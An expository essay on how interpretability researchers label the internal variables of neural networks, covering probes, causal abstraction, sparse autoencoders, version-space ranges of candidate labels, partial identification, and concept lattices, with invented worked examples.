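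The choice of labels affected how easily probes could extract the state of the board. Li and colleagues had trained probes for "black", "white" and "empty", and only nonlinear probes succeeded. A square that is "mine" is black when Black is to move and white when White is, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels to the other. The activations therefore carry the same information under both sets, but "mine" is much easier to extract. The labels also lead to different predictions about interventions. If a researcher pushes the activations towards "mine" for one square, the model should treat that square as black on Black's turns and as white on White's.

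Yetman objects that Harding's conditions apply relative to a task, whereas a map of Toronto helps to explain journeys between any two points in the city. Considering a wider range of behaviour is useful for labelling, because two labels that lead to the same predictions on one task may lead to different predictions on another. Yetman also drops the condition about misrepresentation. A map that showed only the highways correctly would serve a driver who stayed on them, and a driver who used a perfect map upside down would reliably fail. Success and failure therefore depend on how the system uses a representation as well as on whether it is accurate.

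But the four conditions leave open which of two correlated properties a state represents, and Yetman deliberately offers no account of what determines content. In one case the paper discusses, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements using a language model's activations. Accuracy was between 72% and 97% on the original kinds of statement but fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently detected something that was only correlated with truth. Yetman replies that the activations still carry information about truth, if only indirectly, much as the brain gets information about objects from early visual cells that respond to patterns on the retina. That is a reasonable defence of using probes, but it doesn't justify the label "truth" until someone shows that the model uses the activations as information about truth.

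### Causal abstraction

Harding's tests each examine one property, whereas Geiger and colleagues test a hypothesis about a whole calculation. The researcher writes down a high-level causal model, which is a small set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others, and maps each variable to a place in the network. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the model always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

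Researchers make the corresponding change with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the source, and copy the activations at the chosen place. They then run the network on a second input, the base, and paste the copied activations in at the same place before the run continues.

Geiger and colleagues use a network that adds three digits *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *x* + *y* at some location *L*, carries *z* separately, and then adds the two. With a base of (*x*, *y*, *z*) and a source of (*x*′, *y*′, *z*′), copying *L* should therefore give

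output = *x*′ + *y*′ + *z*

The network normally outputs 6 for the base (1, 2, 3). Copying *L* from the source (4, 5, 6) should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Other labels for *L* predict other results, provided the rest of the network supplies whatever *L* does not. The table adds a second source, (7, 0, 4).

| Label for location *L* | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 0, 4) |
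|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two digits | 12 | 10 |
| First digit | 9 | 12 |
| Second digit | 9 | 4 |
| Third digit | 9 | 7 |
| Sum of all three digits | 15 | 11 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

An output of 12 in the first experiment would support "sum of the first two digits" and count against every other label in the table. An output of 9 would fit three labels, because each digit of that source happens to be 3 larger than the matching digit in the base. With the second source, each of those three labels implies a different output.

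Neither experiment rules out the label "last digit of the sum of the first two", since both pairs of digits add up to less than ten. A source beginning with 7 and 8 would distinguish the two labels, because the output should be 18 if the variable holds the sum and 8 if it holds only the last digit. With only a thousand possible inputs, a researcher could try all million pairs of base and source. A language model has too many possible inputs for this, so the label depends on which pairs the researcher chose.

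A probe at *L* might also detect the third digit, because *L* can receive information from all three inputs. If copying *L* never carries the source's third digit into the output, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the network does not causally represent that digit there. The method can therefore rule out a label that a probe would support.

They also applied it to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset with many quantifiers and negations. A classifier based on BERT answered 88% correctly and partly matched a tree-shaped logical model of the task. A simpler network answered 46% correctly and did not match it. Partial matches like BERT's are harder to interpret than the digit example. The definition also needs to limit the map, because an arbitrarily complicated map could match a network to almost any calculation.

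Harding has a more basic worry about copying. A researcher who replaces the activations for "waltzes" with those from a sentence containing an uncontroversial noun is assuming that the model represented that other noun correctly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. In the digit example, the network might have the wrong value at *L* even though the correct value of *S* is known for every input.

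### Features of the dataset and features of the model

Recovery methods such as SAEs usually work on activations alone, and the view based on use implies that this could produce the wrong variables as well as the wrong labels. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the fullest argument for this. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe their patterns concisely, from features of the model, which make the model's own computation as simple as possible to describe. Features of the activations may come from the dataset.

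In one of the post's examples, a network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and treats them independently, but every pair in the data happens to lie on the same complicated curve. The activations will contain some version of that curve, and a researcher who decomposes them may find a variable for position along it. That variable would describe the data accurately, but the network makes no use of the relationship between *x* and *y*. A second researcher could find the same variable, so the kind of agreement that condensation is supposed to provide would not show that the network uses the variable.

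In another example, the inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four units will still tend to assign one to each combination, for the same reason that the sparsity rule favoured a "French contracts" unit. Here, though, the later layers' separate use of colour and shape counts against that assignment.

In a third example, ten neurons together approximate *x*². The next layer uses one weighted combination of them, and the other nine independent directions are by-products. Nothing in the activations distinguishes that combination, so a method that analyzes only the activations is unlikely to find it.

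One reader commented that the first problem can largely be solved by checking how a variable affects the output. The post's defenders answered that this gives some evidence, but that a direction merely close to the one the model uses will also affect the output. For the third example, another comment suggested analysing gradients as well as activations. The gradient measures how the output changes with each neuron and always points along the combination that the next layer uses, so this analysis recovers the right direction. The suggestion supports the post's main claim, because the gradient adds information about later computation.

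Readers also questioned whether the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" matters. They argued that the combined effect of the red-square and red-circle units should equal the effect of red, so a person who knows about both units could work out the effect of red. In their view, an SAE is useful if it shows in human terms what information the model has, even if it divides that information differently. One of the post's defenders objected that individual neurons also preserve all the information, more faithfully than an SAE does, and that researchers abandoned them because they divide it badly.

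The same defender accepted that SAEs don't always learn combinations. If three features from each of two families are active together, a code with one unit per pairing needs nine active units, while a code with one unit per feature needs only six. But the model might still not use the sparser code. The defenders agreed that the argument is not decisive. The examples are small networks built to make the point, and they show that dataset features and model features can differ, but not how often they do in a large language model.

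### Labels with the same role

How the model uses a variable can therefore rule out labels that activations alone cannot, but some competing labels remain. In the digit network, suppose *L* stores the first two digits separately and a later layer adds them. Copying *L* from (4, 5, 6) still gives 12, and every other interchange gives the same result as if *L* stored the sum. Both "the first two digits" and "sum of the first two digits" therefore pass the test.

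Further experiments could distinguish these two labels, for example by copying only part of *L* and checking whether the output changes as if just one digit had been replaced. But no experiment could distinguish "sum of the first two digits" from "total minus the third digit", because the two always have the same value. Someone who holds the view can reasonably say that both phrases describe the same content, since nothing in the network could depend on the difference.

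That reply works less well for "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which mean different things. A holder of the view would then look at how the model uses the variable more widely. "Creature with a heart" is the better label if the variable makes a language model more likely to mention a pulse, and "creature with kidneys" is better if it makes the model more likely to mention dialysis. If no such difference appears anywhere, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of two correlated properties the activations represent. It is hard to know when to stop looking, because a failure to separate two properties may only mean that nobody has found the right intervention.

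The direction that makes a language model refuse requests raises the same difficulty. Joshi and colleagues point out that if turning it up produces more refusals, this supports a claim about that effect only under the conditions tested. The direction might represent "harmful request" or "decline to answer", and counting refusals would not distinguish the two. Researchers might be able to distinguish them by turning the direction up and asking the model whether a request is harmful.

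### When inputs and outputs suggest different labels

A variable's use includes both what activates it and what it does, and these can point to different labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance. Turning it up makes the model produce words about war. Neither topic explains the unit well alone, but together they suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

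They compared labels made from a unit's top examples with labels made from its effects. For the second kind, they either calculated which words the unit's direction favours in the model's final layer, or turned the unit up and recorded which words became more likely. They then tested every label in two ways:

- **Inputs:** a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated it more on average.
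- **Outputs:** a language model saw texts written with the unit turned up and two sets written with other units turned up, and the label passed if the judge matched it to the right set.

Each kind of label did better on the test that matched the evidence behind it. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1, labels from top examples passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for labels from the two methods based on effects. For one group of SAE units in Gemma 2, labels from top examples passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for the effect-based labels. Guessing would give 33% on that test. Labels that combined all three sources consistently beat those from any single method on both tests. The tests are lenient, especially the input test, which a vague label can pass easily, but the results show that labels from top examples leave out part of what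 many variables do.

Some units are much easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one that makes a model produce words related to reputation. Its inputs have no simple description, because it is active wherever such words are likely to come next, and those contexts have little else in common.

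Labelling a variable by its effects alone suits people who want to steer a model, but it discards evidence about what the variable responds to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a variable's role includes both what it responds to and what it affects. A more promising approach is to look for a content that explains both. Williams and colleagues describe content in roughly this way, as the task-relevant condition that explains why the internal variables interact as they do.

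Suppose a unit is active on plural nouns, such as "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet", and makes plural verbs such as "are" more likely. The label "plural noun" describes the unit's inputs, and "plural verb" describes its outputs. "The subject is plural" explains both why "keys" activates the unit and why "are" should follow. Unlike "plural noun", it also predicts that the unit will stay inactive on "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets".

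"Use a plural verb" also accounts for both sides, but it is an instruction, not a description. Yetman's account covers only representations that describe how things are, so it doesn't settle whether this unit is a description or an instruction. If the unit affects only the verb, there may be little reason to prefer either label. If another part of the model also uses it to write "they" instead of "it" in the next sentence, only "the subject is plural" explains both effects.

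## The view that a description should give the range of labels still possible

If nobody has tested whether the unit for plural nouns also affects the choice between "they" and "it", the labels "the subject is plural" and "use a plural verb" both still fit. On the third view, researchers should publish both, because publishing only one would overstate the evidence. Most would publish only one. Readers who see only "the subject is plural" can't tell whether the researchers ruled out the other label or never considered it.

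Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a hypothetical model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its users attribute a decision to a neuron labelled "lung opacity", but the neuron actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If the markings appear on the images of that hospital's sicker patients, both labels fit its data and can be told apart only when a different hospital adopts the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states more generally that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data.

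The usual alternative to a range is to pick the simplest label that fits. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, objects to this practice across the sciences. He quotes Milton Friedman, who advised scientists in 1953 to choose one hypothesis among those that fit and admitted that the choice must be partly arbitrary. Friedman did not consider giving the predictions of all the hypotheses that fit. Manski also knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. With labels, it is often unclear which one is simpler. "Dog" is more familiar to English speakers than "canine", but that doesn't show that it is the simpler label for a model's variable.

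### Version spaces and partial identification

The idea of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence has a long history in AI. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a method for learning rules from positive and negative examples, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The version space is the set of all candidate rules consistent with the examples so far. The method removes the candidates that conflict with each new example, and finds every remaining rule without going back to revise earlier steps.

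If the candidates run from narrow to broad, the program needs to store only the narrowest and broadest that still fit, because everything between them also fits. A positive example removes any candidate too narrow to include it, which makes the narrow end broader. A negative example removes any candidate broad enough to include it, which makes the broad end narrower.

Economists developed a similar approach for numbers, called partial identification. It deals with cases where the data would not fix a value even if the sample were infinitely large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a label correctly predicts whether a variable is active on 95% of photographs. Photographs make up 90% of the images the model will meet, and the other 10% are drawings, which nobody has tested. The label's overall accuracy is then

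0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × *a*

where *a*, its accuracy on drawings, could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall figure therefore lies between 0.855 and 0.955. Testing more photographs would make the 0.95 more precise but would leave the interval almost as wide.

Assumptions can narrow the interval. If the label is at least as accurate as a coin flip on drawings, the lower end rises to 0.905. If it is exactly as accurate on drawings as on photographs, the interval shrinks to the single value 0.95, but that result depends on an assumption nobody has checked. Under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. He argues that weak assumptions can win wide agreement while strong ones divide people, and that scientists should be open about what they don't know if they want the public to trust their knowledge.

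Partial identification has another meaning in machine learning. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) calls a model partially identifiable if a researcher can uniquely recover some of its learned features. Manski's bounds instead describe how far the evidence narrows down an answer.

### From dog to canine

A literature search found no published use of version spaces or of Manski's bounds for labelling internal variables, so the following example is invented. The candidate labels, from narrow to broad, are dog, canine, carnivoran (a member of the order of mammals that includes dogs, cats and bears), mammal and animal. A researcher shows the model five pictures.

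| Picture | Variable | Labels removed | Labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle, beagle | Active | None | Dog to animal |
| Car | Silent | None | Dog to animal |
| Trout | Silent | Animal | Dog to mammal |
| Cat | Silent | Carnivoran, mammal | Dog to canine |

The car makes no difference, since none of the five labels applies to cars. The trout rules out only "animal". After the cat, the narrowest label still possible is "dog" and the broadest is "canine".

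Only a canine that is not a dog, such as a wolf, would decide between "dog" and "canine". If the variable is active on the wolf, "dog" is too narrow, and if it is inactive, "canine" is too broad. A collection of pet photographs may contain no such animals, and adding more photographs of dogs would not narrow the range of possible labels.

The range "dog to canine" is still informative. Both labels predict that the variable will be active on a spaniel and inactive on a horse, so a user can rely on those predictions without choosing between the labels. The range also helps with planning experiments. When four labels were left, from dog to mammal, the cat was a good test because it would remove two of them whatever the result. A horse would have removed only one if the variable had been inactive.

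But if the poodle and the beagle were wearing collars and the cat was not, "animal wearing a collar" would also fit all the pictures. It is neither broader nor narrower than "dog", since some dogs have no collar and some cats have one. The interval from dog to canine leaves it out, and extending the interval along the same chain would not include it without also bringing back labels that the cat had ruled out.

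The researcher can add a collared version of each of the five labels to the list. All five new labels fit, from "dog wearing a collar" to "animal wearing a collar", so with "dog" and "canine", seven labels now fit. The narrowest is "dog wearing a collar", but there are two broadest labels, "canine" and "animal wearing a collar", and neither includes the other. Mitchell's method can handle this by storing several labels at each end. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, organises such branching orders into concept lattices.

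Listing the labels still possible reveals more of the missing tests. If the variable were active for a dog without a collar, only "dog" and "canine" would remain, and if it were inactive, the five collared labels would remain. A cat with a collar would leave three labels if the variable were active and four if it were inactive. Someone who had published "dog" after the first four kinds of picture would have had no particular reason to test either animal.

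### Ranges when the evidence is noisy

Real variables rarely behave as neatly as this one. If the variable failed to activate on one blurred image of a beagle, a strict version space would discard all five original labels, since all of them apply to beagles. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a textbook treatment, warns that the set of candidates easily becomes empty this way. *Generalizing Version Spaces* partly overcomes the problem by finding the candidates that each piece of evidence allows and keeping those that every piece allows. An unreliable observation can then rule out fewer candidates than a reliable one.

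It also isn't obvious when a neuron counts as active. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) used images that produced at least 80% of a neuron's highest activation as positive examples and those that produced at most 20% as negative ones. It treated the resulting labels as hypotheses that later tests might reject. One label was about crosswalks, but some of the positive images seemed to contain none, so a strict version space would have excluded that label.

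The range can change with the activation cut-off. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that in some layers a neuron's lower activations matched general concepts such as "building" or "sky", while higher ones matched increasingly specific objects. A researcher who counts only strong activity might therefore get "dog to canine" for a variable whose weaker activity fits "mammal". Both ranges could be accurate if each is given with its cut-off.

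A more practical rule is to score every label and keep each one whose score is not reliably worse than the best. A simple score, though not always a good one, is the share of images on which the label applies exactly when the variable is active. Yan and colleagues give a margin of error for it. If *n* images come at random from the relevant population and there are *m* candidate labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured score is within

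*r* = √( ln(2*m*/δ) / 2*n* )

of its true value. The best label's measured score could be too low by *r* and a rival's too high by *r*, so a label can trail the leader by as much as 2*r* and still be the true best.

The scores below are invented. With five labels and δ = 0.05, *r* is about 0.036 for 2,000 images, so the rule keeps labels within 0.073 of the top score. For 20,000 images, *r* is about 0.012 and the rule keeps labels within 0.023.

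| Label | Measured score | With 2,000 images | With 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.94 | Keep | Keep |
| Canine | 0.94 | Keep | Keep |
| Carnivoran | 0.88 | Keep | Drop |
| Mammal | 0.79 | Drop | Drop |
| Animal | 0.70 | Drop | Drop |

"Carnivoran" remains possible in the smaller test only because of sampling error, and more images of the same kind rule it out. Those images cannot separate "dog" from "canine", which tie because the images include no wild canines. A published range should give the reason each label remains possible, since the remedies differ.

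The margin is cautious because it allows for the worst case across all the labels at once. Comparing two labels only on the images where they disagree would usually require less data, but other scores can require much more. One such score is AUROC, the chance that a variable is more active on a random image to which the label applies than on a random image to which it doesn't. Its margin grows as the concept becomes rarer. If one image in a thousand shows the concept, the formula from Yan and colleagues gives a margin about 32 times as wide as the one for simple agreement. Ranges for rare and specific concepts may therefore be very wide unless researchers deliberately collect examples.

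### Would probabilities be better?

A range doesn't say which of its members is most likely, and a probability for each label would. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two labels after seeing the data:

P(dog | data) / P(canine | data) = [P(data | dog) / P(data | canine)] × [P(dog) / P(canine)]

If the data contain no wild canines, the two labels predict the same observations and the likelihood ratio is 1. A researcher who began with 70% on "dog" and 30% on "canine" will still have those odds after seeing a million poodles, and one who began with the opposite odds will keep them too. If the first researcher published the 70% without the starting odds, it would look like a finding, although it comes entirely from the starting assumption.

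"Dog" and "dog photographed on a weekday" might both fit the pictures. A range includes both labels without ranking them, while a sensible prior, or starting assumption, makes the second unlikely. Someone with good grounds for a prior therefore loses information by reporting only a range. For internal variables, though, it is hard to say where the prior should come from, since there are few variables whose content is already known.

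Yan and colleagues calculate a different sort of probability. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, draws many new sets of images from the original collection, allowing repeats, and runs a labelling algorithm on each. A label's probability is the share of runs that choose it. The method then adds labels to a set, the most frequent first, until together they account for a chosen share of the runs. Their experiments on a vision model used 100 runs and a threshold of 95. Of the published methods the search found, this is the closest to the range view, and it guarantees a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept.

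The guarantee assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every rival's by some fixed margin. "Dog" and "canine" have no such margin on images without wild canines, so the guarantee does not apply in the case where a range is most needed. A program that breaks ties by list order would choose "dog" in all 100 runs, but the result would be stable only because of that order. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the underlying population, but they all reuse the same images.

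The set also depends on the labelling algorithm. When Yan and colleagues applied their method to two existing algorithms, one gave fairly stable and concrete labels, and the other gave more varied and abstract ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".

### Several labels because of several meanings

A list of labels can also mean that the variable responds to several different things. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, designed a method to produce lists of this kind for language models. PRISM works in three steps:

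1. It ranks text excerpts by the variable's average activation and samples 1,000 of them from the top 1%. This gives a wider spread than taking only the few highest.
2. It converts each excerpt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and sorts the excerpts into five clusters of similar texts.
3. It gives a language model the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster and asks for a short description of what they share.

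A separate score measures how similar the five descriptions are, and low similarity suggests a polysemantic variable. Seven people rated eight variables in the same way, and their ratings broadly agreed with the scores. They gave one GPT-2 XL neuron an average of 0.40, close to PRISM's 0.38. By contrast, the descriptions of one SAE unit all referred to time.

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it and compared the variable's activity on these with its activity on 1,000 random texts. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

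| Variables | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE units | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE units | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The "best of five" column favors PRISM because it picks the winning description after the test, while each rival has only one attempt. On average, PRISM's descriptions roughly match the best rival for GPT-2 XL neurons and do worse elsewhere. For the Gemma Scope units, even the best of five scores below the rival, and the average is below chance, meaning the units tended to be less active on the matching texts than on random ones. The extra descriptions may still be useful despite a low average, because a unit may respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another. But the results are better evidence that one of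 PRISM's five descriptions often fits a neuron well than that all five do.

PRISM's lists are meant to record polysemanticity, whereas a range records underdetermination. A description can combine the two, as in "tax forms, and also something between dogs and canines". PRISM doesn't separate them, because it always asks for five descriptions, even for a variable with only one meaning. Kopf and colleagues found that using more clusters improves the best description but lowers the average quality, because it splits coherent patterns. They acknowledge that with a fixed number of clusters, PRISM may miss important concepts.

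### The list of candidates

Critics can object that a range depends on which labels the researcher thought of. If "canine" had not been on the list, the cat would have left "dog" as the only possible label, and the range would have looked like a firm conclusion. This dependence is part of the textbook account of version spaces. According to that account, people sometimes call the method unbiased because its only bias lies in the choice of candidates, but that choice can greatly affect the result.

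Making the list as long as possible doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it includes every possible set of pictures. The narrowest remaining set is "this poodle or this beagle", and the broadest is "anything except this trout, this car and this cat". Each remaining set that contains a given untested picture has a counterpart that differs only in leaving it out, so exactly half of the remaining sets imply that the variable will be active on that picture, whatever it shows. A range can help predict new cases only if somebody has already excluded most of the logical possibilities.

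A single label also depends on which candidates were considered, though the label usually doesn't show this. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) sorts the images that strongly activate a neuron into clusters, picks a label for each cluster from a predefined set of concepts, and then tests it. For one neuron in a vision model, it gives specific labels such as "Short Dense Coat", where older methods may offer only "Dog". It can give that label only because the set contains the phrase. Publishing the candidates alongside the range at least lets other researchers add to them and repeat the elimination.

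The description should also give the best label's score along with the range. A strict version space becomes empty when no label on the list fits the evidence, but the rule for noisy data always keeps at least one label, even if it fits poorly. For example, the best match for the neuron labelled "pool table" was weak, so a range containing only that label would still be a poor description.

### When the range is wide

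The other common objection is that wide ranges are of little practical use, but that depends on the decision. For example, someone at a dog show can use the variable to count dogs without knowing whether it represents dogs or canines, because no wolves will be there.

A wildlife reserve that wants an alarm for stray dogs has a harder choice. Suppose that having a person check each alarm costs 2 units whichever label is right. Relying on the variable alone costs nothing if "dog" is right and 10 units if "canine" is right, because wolves would also set off the alarm. The reserve can compare the options by regret, which is how much more an option costs than the best one available.

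| Option | Regret if "dog" is right | Regret if "canine" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the variable | 0 | 8 |
| Check each alarm | 2 | 0 |

Checking has the smaller worst-case regret, so a cautious manager would choose it without first settling the label. Manski recommends this general approach for public policy, where planners can combine bounds with a rule for decisions under uncertainty without having to accept one theory. The checks might also supply the missing wolf.

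Ranges don't suit every user. A researcher searching a million SAE units for those related to one topic needs a short main label for each, and can consult the range only for the few units that look promising. Producing the ranges also takes a lot of work, since each one requires a list of rival labels and inputs that could distinguish them. Some ranges will never narrow. For example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may both remain possible whatever inputs the model is given. Listing both is accurate, but it leaves open whether one of them is the right label or nothing makes either of them right.

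## Placing variables in a lattice of concepts

A concept lattice can include branching labels such as "canine" and "animal wearing a collar". Researchers can also build one without starting from labels, by ordering the sets of inputs on which a model's variables are active. This method is called formal concept analysis. The mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced it in the early 1980s to derive concepts from a table of objects and their properties. For a neural network, the objects are inputs, and the properties are the variables active on them.

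### A table of inputs and variables

Suppose three variables respond to four pictures as follows.

| Input | N1 | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | Active | Active | Active |
| Wolf | Active | Active | Silent |
| Cat | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Car | Silent | Silent | Active |

Two maps connect the rows and the columns. The map *f* takes a set of inputs and returns the variables that are active on all of them, so *f*({wolf}) = {N1, N2}. The map *g* takes a set of variables and returns the inputs on which all of them are active, so *g*({N1, N2}) = {poodle, wolf}. Adding inputs can only reduce the variables they share, and adding variables can only reduce the inputs they share. For any set of inputs *A* and any set of variables *M*,

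*A* ⊆ *g*(*M*) exactly when *M* ⊆ *f*(*A*)

Applying *f* and then *g* to a set of inputs gives its closure, the smallest set that contains those inputs and can be defined as all the inputs on which certain variables are active together. The closure of {wolf} is {poodle, wolf}, and applying *f* and *g* again gives the same set.

A formal concept pairs a closed set of inputs, called its extent, with all the variables that are active on the whole set, called its intent. N2 alone picks out the poodle and the wolf, but the intent of that pair also includes N1, which is active on both. The table has five formal concepts:

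| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| Poodle, wolf, cat, car | None |
| Poodle, wolf, cat | N1 |
| Poodle, wolf | N1, N2 |
| Poodle, car | N3 |
| Poodle | N1, N2, N3 |

The variables form a lattice when ordered by inclusion of their extents, the sets of inputs on which they are active. The lattice has two branches from all four inputs down to the poodle, one through the animals and then the canines, and one through {poodle, car}. Any two nodes have a meet, the largest node contained in both, and a join, the smallest node containing both. The meet of {poodle, wolf} and {poodle, car} is {poodle}. A join can include inputs that are in neither node. Here the join is all four inputs, including the cat, because no variable is active on only the poodle, the wolf and the car.

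### Bounds on "wolf"

No node in this lattice contains the wolf alone. The smallest one that contains it also contains the poodle, and no node fits inside {wolf}. Joint activity therefore gives only these bounds:

∅ ⊆ {wolf} ⊆ {poodle, wolf}

A version space narrows as researchers test more inputs, but more inputs cannot tighten this upper bound. Only another variable could do that.

Zdzisław Pawlak developed rough sets, a related way of bounding concepts, in the early 1980s. He grouped together objects that cannot be distinguished using the available information. A concept's lower approximation is the union of the groups that lie wholly inside it, and its upper approximation is the union of the groups that overlap it. Without N3, the poodle and the wolf have identical rows, so the groups are {poodle, wolf}, {cat} and {car}. "Wolf" then has the same bounds as in the lattice. "Pet", which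 covers the poodle and the cat, has the lower approximation {cat} and the upper approximation {poodle, wolf, cat}.

With N3 back in the table, Pawlak's method isolates the wolf, because the wolf is the only input on which N2 is active and N3 is silent. The lattice doesn't isolate it, because *g* counts only activity, but it would if the researcher added a column for "N3 is silent". The variables therefore carry enough information to isolate wolves, even though they can't do so by being active together. A later layer could easily use that information, for example by subtracting N3 from N2.

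A large SAE has tens of thousands of units, so if a pattern includes which units are inactive as well as which are active, nearly every input may have its own pattern. Almost any set of inputs would then count as exactly definable. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies combinations of a few units that are active together and leaves the other units unrestricted.

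### Which concepts a combination of units can pick out

Zhang and colleagues define a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. They defend this on practical grounds, since researchers already label units by looking at sets of examples. A human concept and an SAE unit then become the same kind of thing, and one can measure how well they match. They distinguish three levels of match:

- **Detection:** the units are all active on every input in the concept, and possibly on others.
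- **Separation:** they are all active on the inputs in the concept and on no other inputs in the data.
- **Approximation:** the region of activation space where they are all active differs from the concept by at most a chosen amount, counting places where no data fall.

In the table, N2 detects "wolf" and separates "canine", but it may not approximate "canine". Its active region could stretch far beyond the poodle and the wolf, over activations that none of the four pictures produces but a new picture might. Those extra activations don't affect separation, but they count against approximation. The approximation error is ν(*C* Δ θ), where *C* is the concept, θ is the active region, ν is a chosen weighting of the space, and *C* Δ θ contains the points that belong to *C* or θ but not both.

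Geometry limits what separation can achieve. A unit in a standard SAE, which uses an activation function called ReLU, is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Let *D* be the inputs outside the concept, and let Conv be the convex hull, the smallest region that contains a set and every straight line between its points. Zhang and colleagues prove that one such unit can separate the concept if and only if

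Conv(*C*) ∩ cl(Conv(*D*)) = ∅

and that some finite combination can do so if and only if

Conv(*C*) ∩ cl(*D*) = ∅

where cl adds any limit points at the edge of a set.

Three inputs at positions −2, 0 and 2 on a line illustrate both conditions. A single unit that is active above 1 separates the input at 2. No single unit can separate the input at 0, because it lies between the other two, but two units can if one is active above −1 and the other below 1, since 0 is the only input where both are active. Each of these two units is active on two of the three inputs, so either might look polysemantic when examined alone. No number of ReLU units can separate a concept that covers −2 and 2 but not 0 in this way, because its convex hull contains 0.

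In a Top-K SAE, by contrast, only the *k* highest-scoring units are active on each input, so whether a unit is active depends on the other units' scores. In an example from the paper, three units have scores 1, *x* + 2 and 2 − *x*, and *k* is 2. The first unit is active at *x* = −2 and *x* = 2 but not at *x* = 0, where the other two both score 2. A single Top-K unit can therefore pick out the set that no combination of ReLU units could.

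Combinations also greatly increase the number of concepts an SAE might represent. With *d* units and at most *k* of them per concept, the number of available combinations is

*d* + C(*d*, 2) + … + C(*d*, *k*)

where C(*d*, 2) is the number of pairs, and so on. A thousand units give 500,500 combinations of one or two. This is only an upper limit on the number of concepts, since different combinations can pick out the same inputs. N1, N2 and N3 form seven combinations but pick out only four different sets.

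ReLU units can approximate a concept as closely as one likes if and only if the concept is convex, up to a set of measure zero, but this can take a very large number of units. For a smooth, rounded region in *r* dimensions, where *r* is at least 2, the bound on the error from using *m* flat boundaries shrinks like *m* to the power −2/(*r* − 1). Halving the bound takes twice as many units in 3 dimensions and about 180 times as many in 16.

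These theorems assume that someone can choose the units freely, but training may not find suitable ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained SAEs and scored their units by F1, which equals 2|*C* ∩ θ| / (|*C*| + |θ|), where |·| is the number of inputs in a set. A perfect match scores 1. On artificial two-dimensional data, they examined a concept surrounded by others. The best ReLU unit scored 0.405, and the best combination of units, which used seven, scored 0.887. In a Top-K SAE, combining three units raised the score from 0.441 to 0.958. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, so they show what is possible but overstate how well a typical SAE performs.

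On real data, they tested 15 concepts, made up of ten classes of photographs and five levels of star rating for review sentences. For 13 of them, the best ReLU result needed more than one unit. But for 12, the best result from either kind of SAE came from a single Top-K unit. They also trained SAEs without any photographs of tench, a freshwater fish. A combination of Top-K units formed on other classes still picked out tench with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single unit when the training data included tench. Tench was the easiest class to separate, so scores may be lower for other missing concepts. Still, the lack of a dedicated tench unit doesn't show that the SAE can't distinguish tench from the other classes.

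### From a concept to a variable and back

A researcher who searches the table for a wolf variable will choose N2, because its F1 for "wolf" is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for N1 and zero for N3. A second researcher who starts with N2 and looks for a label will choose "canine", which fits it perfectly. Neither has made a mistake, but the best label for the first researcher's "wolf variable" is "canine".

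Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens on artificial data with overlapping concepts. They chose the best combination of units for each concept, then looked for the concept that best fitted those units. When a concept's closure contained another whole concept, the second search returned a different concept 83% of the time with ReLU SAEs and 80% with Top-K SAEs. When a concept lay inside another's closure but its own closure contained no others, this happened 2.5% and 4.8% of the time. Someone who finds a variable by searching for a particular meaning should therefore also check whether another label fits it better.

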